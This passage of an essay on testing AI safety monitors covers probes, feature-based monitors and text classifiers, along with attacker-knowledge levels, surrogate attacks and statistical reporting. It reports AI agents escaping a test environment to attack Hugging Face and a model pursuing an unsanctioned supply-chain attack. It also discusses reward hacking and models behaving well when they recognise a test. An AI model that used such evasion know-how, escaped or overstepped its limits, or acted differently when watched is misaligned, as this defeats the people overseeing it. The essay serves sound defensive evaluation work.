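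Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two encouraging results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

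Both results are for the whole system, so they do not show what the probes contributed. If the September case was a frontier training run, the probes may have played no part in it. The replay was also a static test, since the agents had acted without reference to the expanded monitoring. OpenAI says it also red-teams the system, which would be a better test if the red-teamers know how the probes work.

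Other companies are also building probes for misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and presents its probes as an efficient way to detect it in real time. Despite the title, this finding doesn't establish that models know they are cheating. The signal could reflect the model's awareness, but it could also reflect features of the tasks that make cheating possible.

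Human red-teaming is only a partial test of probes like these, because a model may also learn to evade them during training. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that the Anthropic and Google papers do not address this problem, because both focus on misuse.

### Who attacked, and with what knowledge

The three systems for which attack results are available differ in nearly every respect:

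| System | What the probe reads | Who attacked | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model's activations throughout an exchange | Paid red-teamers | The system's refusals, sample questions and grading criteria | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Google's selected probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash | One middle layer, on the user's input only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt per request | Nothing directly, but Google had tuned its instructions against a monitor | 42.5% of rewritten attacks missed |
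| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Patterns in the agents' internal activity | OpenAI's own agents, in a recorded incident | Nothing about the expanded monitoring | The whole system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape |

The table's results for Anthropic and Google measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's probe is much better. Anthropic counted attacks that worked on most of eight questions, while Google counted single requests that its probe failed to flag. Anthropic's result also includes the text classifier and Claude's own refusals. Google chose the harder subject, and its probe had no access to the reply.

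None of these tests included an attacker who trained a copy of the probe. Such an attacker did well against an ordinary probe in the activation watermarking study, but had access to the original language model. The weights of Claude and Gemini are not public, so an outsider cannot read their activations and would have to train the copy on another model. Nobody has reported how well an attack developed that way would work against Claude or Gemini. A monitor that uses a public SAE on an open model lacks this protection, because anyone can compute the same features. Anthropic's red-team result is therefore a poor guide to how well such a monitor would withstand attack.

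## What test would show whether a feature-based monitor holds up?

An informative test would have skilled attackers try to defeat a feature-based monitor, a raw-activation probe and a text classifier, and would give the attackers more information about all three at each stage. Nobody appears to have published such a test for sparse features, but guidance on testing image classifiers and AI safeguards covers most of its parts.

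### A claim that could turn out false

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. "Detects fraud" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that an attacker with the training data but not the weights gets useful help with at most 10% of a fixed list of fraud requests after 40 hours of work, while the monitor flags at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

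Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence needs stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without them, either no experiment can refute the defence or a trivial one can. They also show why random sampling cannot establish a system's worst-case behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker searches for failures directly.

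### Three monitors on equal terms

All three monitors should guard the same language model and learn from the same labelled exchanges, and the two activation monitors should read the same layer. Aremu and colleagues matched their probe to their keyed monitor in this way, but their text guards were ready-made models that had been trained differently. Here the tester would instead fine-tune the text classifier on the shared exchanges. Each builder should get the same number of tries at choosing settings such as pooling, because gains from extra tuning are easy to mistake for a better method.

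A fourth monitor, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, would be easy to add and would help explain any gap between the monitors. If attackers evade the feature-based monitor much more often than this probe, the problem is probably in how the features were selected or weighted. If they evade both equally often, but evade the raw-activation probe less often, the SAE has probably lost information the monitor needs.

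The tester then sets every monitor's threshold on the same fresh harmless exchanges. With 100,000 exchanges and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, each monitor raises about 100 false alarms, which puts the true rate between about 0.08% and 0.12%. The tester should include some harmless exchanges with the same unusual forms as the attacks and report their false-positive rate separately, in case a monitor has learned to detect the form rather than the harm.

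*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that developers should report results for each major way they offer a model, since different customers may get different safeguards.

### One level of knowledge at a time

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence, except for any secret that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract by querying the system. A feature-based monitor's weights meet neither condition well. Retraining on the same data gives much the same weights, and a monitor that blocks replies reveals something about its weights with every refusal.

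Full knowledge is therefore a sensible final level, but testing only that level would not show which piece of information helped the attacker, so the tester should add one piece at a time. Human attackers cannot forget what they learned at an earlier level, so the tester should randomly assign different people to each level. An automated attacker can be restarted from scratch at each level.

The invented results below show how to read such a test. Each row adds to what the attacker knows in the row above, and the figures are miss rates at the same false-positive rate.

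| What the attacker has | Feature-based monitor | Raw-activation probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| The method | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| The training data and the means to build a surrogate | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| The monitor's yes-or-no answers | 70% | 55% | 60% |
| The weights | 96% | 94% | 95% |

A static test would favour the feature-based monitor here. But someone who used public training data and a public SAE would do better with the probe, because the feature-based monitor's miss rate rises sharply at the third level. The last row would not help much in choosing between them.

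### Budgets and effort

The tester should set the hours, attempts, computing power and money for attacking each monitor before the test begins. Otherwise the tester may stop once the result looks good, and a monitor that was attacked less can seem more robust. Cunningham and colleagues compared vulnerabilities per attempt because their systems had received very different amounts of red-teaming. This helps, but not every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Later ones may benefit from experience, or they may come after the easy ideas have run out.

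*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes plotting how many harmful requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the hours that person has spent. The curve distinguishes a monitor that fails in the first hour from one that holds for weeks, even if both fail eventually. Some red-teamers would be contractors chosen for their skill at evading safeguards and paid a wage plus a bonus for success, while others would join through a public reward programme and be paid only when they succeed. None would own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a release.

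Account bans need separate treatment because red-teamers who keep losing accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adding time to their total, instead of banning them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

The curves can also feed into an estimate of risk. Let p_pre(t) be a person's chance of causing serious harm after working for time t with an unguarded model, and p_post(t) the chance with a guarded one. If the person makes Q requests a day and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes E(r) extra days, then

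p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose someone needs 100 requests for a harmful project and makes five a day. If evading the monitor takes 30 days in total, they need 50 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 20. How much harm this delay prevents depends on how many people would give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It suits projects that need many requests and is much less useful when a few replies are enough to cause serious harm.

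### Is the reply still harmful?

An evasion should count only if the reply gives real help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write a rubric for each dangerous question, listing points that a useful answer would contain. A grader then counted how many of those points a reply covered. Dividing by the score of an unguarded model gives the relative helpfulness *g*, and an attack succeeds if

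s ≤ τ and g ≥ c

where *s* is the monitor's score, τ is its threshold and *c* is the required level of help. The choice of *c* affects the result, so a tester should report more than one. When Sharma and colleagues required half the detail of an unguarded model, no red-teamer answered all ten questions. When they required a similar level of detail, no one answered more than six.

Testers can also apply a disguise to difficult but harmless questions to see how much it reduces the model's accuracy, as Cunningham and colleagues did. A large drop may protect against novices, who often cannot tell which parts of an answer are wrong, but an expert might still find the answer useful.

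Grading with a rubric can also produce errors, since a reply may mention the right points and still be useless. People who don't know which monitor an attack targeted should therefore check a sample of the grades.

The results should report both the miss rate among harmful replies and the attacker's success rate across all attempts, because the miss rate also leaves out how hard the harmful replies were to obtain. Suppose 1,000 attempts against one monitor produce 20 harmful replies, 18 of them unflagged, while 1,000 attempts against another produce 400, with 120 unflagged. The first monitor misses 90% of harmful replies and the second only 30%, but the attacker succeeds in 1.8% of attempts against the first and 12% against the second.

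The tester should also record the monitor's score throughout every attempt. One attack reported to Sharma and colleagues at first looked like a complete success, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered. Recorded scores would let a tester trace such a failure to the surrounding software rather than the classifier.

### Was the attack strong enough?

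An attack may fail because the monitor is robust, or because the attacker made a mistake or chose a method that does not suit this monitor. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a defence with attacks that were not adapted to it is "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were developed against older defences. They want researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to show that it fails.

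In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) began by reading each paper for reasons its defence might fail. For a feature-based monitor, possible reasons include features with negative weights, narrow features that replace general ones, and content lost in the reconstruction. An informed attacker would try these weaknesses first, so a test should cover them.

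Several checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend also apply to language models. One is that knowing more should never make an attacker less successful, since the attacker can ignore the extra information. The adaptive attacks on Saiyed and colleagues' Llama models and on Aremu and colleagues' keyed monitor both fail this check, so stronger attacks were presumably available.

This check is especially useful for sparse features, because a feature below its threshold stays at exactly zero however close the input is to activating it. An automated attack that relies on gradual changes in the score may therefore get no useful feedback and fail, even though inputs that evade the monitor exist. If an attacker who sees only the monitor's decisions does better than one who has its weights, the attack using the weights probably failed for this reason.

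The attackers' success rate should also level off as their effort increases. If doubling the attack budget still produces many new evasions, the test ended too early. If attackers no longer have to preserve the harm, they should be able to avoid triggering the monitor every time, if only by asking for something harmless. An automated attack that fails even then isn't working properly.

The tester could also check how reliably teams find flaws by giving ten teams copies of a monitor with a known flaw, without telling them about it. For example, the tester could train the monitor on data in which academic formatting predicts harmlessness, which is the flaw in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. If only four teams find the flaw within the budget, any one team could easily miss a similar flaw in the real monitor.

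Finally, the tester should combine attacks request by request, counting a request as a success for the attacker if any attack works on it. Suppose one attack works on requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another works on requests 31 to 70. Each succeeds on 40% of requests, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 70%. Several versions of the same attack add much less to this total than one attack that works differently.

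### Retraining and a second attack

Developers repair monitors after a successful attack, so one round of testing is incomplete. A repaired monitor may have learned to recognise the particular attacks in its new training data. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the attacks used to train it probably overstates its robustness.

One solution is to divide the attackers into two groups. The developers receive the first group's successful attacks and retrain all three monitors on them. Both groups then attack the new versions, but the developers never train on the second group's attacks. If a monitor's miss rate on the first group's old attacks falls from 60% to 5%, but both groups still evade it 55% of the time with new ones, the monitor has learned little beyond the old attacks.

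Testers should remeasure the false-positive rate in each round, since a monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. They should also record how long the repair took and how long attackers needed to get around it. A monitor that takes an hour to repair and a month to break again may be practical even though attackers always break it eventually. Developers might find the cause of a failure faster in a feature-based monitor by reading its features, and this test would show whether they do.

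Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer who repairs safeguards every 24 hours. A real novice can use only a few harmful replies a day, but a red-teamer who finds a weakness could work through the whole list of requests before the next repair. The developer therefore also makes a repair after every three requests that a red-teamer fulfils.

The final evaluation needs similar protection. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, forbids companies from training on any part of its evaluations. It reports only overall results so that developers cannot tune their models to individual tasks.

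### How much can the published counts show?

Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming results illustrate how little a small number of successes can establish. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding *k* when the expected number is μ is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

A 95% interval excludes any value of μ that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. For a count of one vulnerability, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing these limits by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts for the version with the probe. The intervals in this table are calculated from the published counts.

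| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare two systems directly. The version with the probe received 22% of all the attempts made on it and on the original pair of classifiers. If the two were equally hard to break, the chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would fall in that 22% is

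0.78¹⁴ + 14 × 0.22 × 0.78¹³ ≈ 0.15

A difference this favourable to the newer system would thus occur by luck about 15% of the time.

This calculation still understates the uncertainty, because one person's attempts are not independent. Someone with a promising idea may send thousands of variations that all succeed or fail for the same reason, so it is safer to count people than attempts. If 100 people had made the 198,000 attempts and one had succeeded, the 95% interval for the share of such people who can break the system would be 0.03% to 5.4%. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and saw no complete success. Even if all 405 had taken part, up to 0.9% of similar attackers might still succeed, and just one of them could help many others by sharing the method.

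Comparing three monitors by counting rare vulnerabilities is inefficient. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.010 per thousand takes about 300,000 independent attempts without a success. Measuring the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds takes far less data when that share is large. If the attacker succeeds on 40% of 500 sufficiently different requests, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Human red-teamers can then concentrate on the monitors that withstand the automated attacks.

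### Is full knowledge too harsh?

Few real attackers will have a monitor's weights, so testing against an attacker who has them might lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The objection justifies reporting results for every level of attacker knowledge, but not omitting the highest. A monitor that withstands a strong, fully informed attack should also withstand weaker ones, and failing that attack doesn't invalidate its results at lower levels. If the monitor is built from an open model, a public SAE and public training data, an attacker can come close to full knowledge using only public material.

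Informed testing also finds faults that developers can fix. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extensive non-public access, including the safety monitor's written reasoning and versions of the models trained only to be helpful. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to improve its product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

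### Publishing the results

Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing code and trained models so that others can check a defence. That advice suited research on image classifiers, but publishing working attacks on a weapons monitor could help people misuse the model. Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by first testing a harmless stand-in, such as a monitor for an innocuous topic that the model is forbidden to discuss, and releasing everything. For the real monitor, they can report the attack privately, wait for a repair, retest it, and then publish the miss rates, the attack budgets and how much the attackers knew about the monitor, but not the attack itself.

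Staged disclosure of this kind requires vendors to have a channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

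The AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support programmes for disclosing ways around AI safeguards. They warn that sorting and managing the reports may take considerable resources, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A private report gives little protection if the developer doesn't act on it, so the researcher and the developer should agree on a deadline in advance. Repairs are harder to complete when other people run their own copies of an open model and its monitor.

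### Paying for the test

Strong human red-teaming takes a lot of time and money. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and estimate that their participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Few academic groups could repeat that for three monitors, five levels of knowledge and several rounds of retraining.

Testers may not need to run the full test, because showing that a monitor fails takes much less work than showing that it holds up. They can start with automated attacks on a small open model and stop if the monitor fails at a level of attacker knowledge it was supposed to withstand. Attacks that succeed against one monitor can be tried on the other two with little extra work, although a fair comparison still requires attacks designed for each. A developer that plans to rely on a monitor to prevent severe harm has a stronger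 reason to fund tests with human attackers and to continue them after release, since new attacks will appear.

### When the model itself misbehaves

The protocol is harder to apply to a monitor for the model's own misconduct, because red-teamers can't produce unprompted deception on demand the way they can write a harmful request. If they instruct the model to lie, the activations may represent obedience or role-play, and a monitor trained on such examples could miss deception that nobody requested.

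Realistic examples are scarce, partly because serious misconduct is probably rare in ordinary use and developers try to train it away when they find it. Successful deception may also go unnoticed, so the known cases are likely to be the more obvious ones. Even a known case can be hard to label, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. Logs of real incidents often contain private or security-sensitive material that companies don't want to share.

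Real cases do exist, such as the unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they depend on) pursued by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute published an examination of why the model did this in October 2026. But one incident may produce thousands of transcripts that all have the same cause, so statistically it may count as a single example. If a monitor caught all of five independent incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 52%. If it caught all of 30, the rate could still be as high as about 12%.

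Researchers can supplement real incidents with models trained to misbehave. To test whether a monitor generalises, they can exclude one kind of misbehaviour, or one way of producing it, from the monitor's training data and measure the miss rate on the excluded cases alone. The results would depend on how closely the trained misbehaviour resembles natural misbehaviour.

Clymer and colleagues' method also assumes that a model behaves in the evaluation as it does in use. They argue that, when novices are seeking dangerous information, the model is unlikely to have a reason to behave differently. A test for misconduct by the model itself cannot rely on that argument, because a model that recognises the test may behave well and leave the monitor with nothing to detect.
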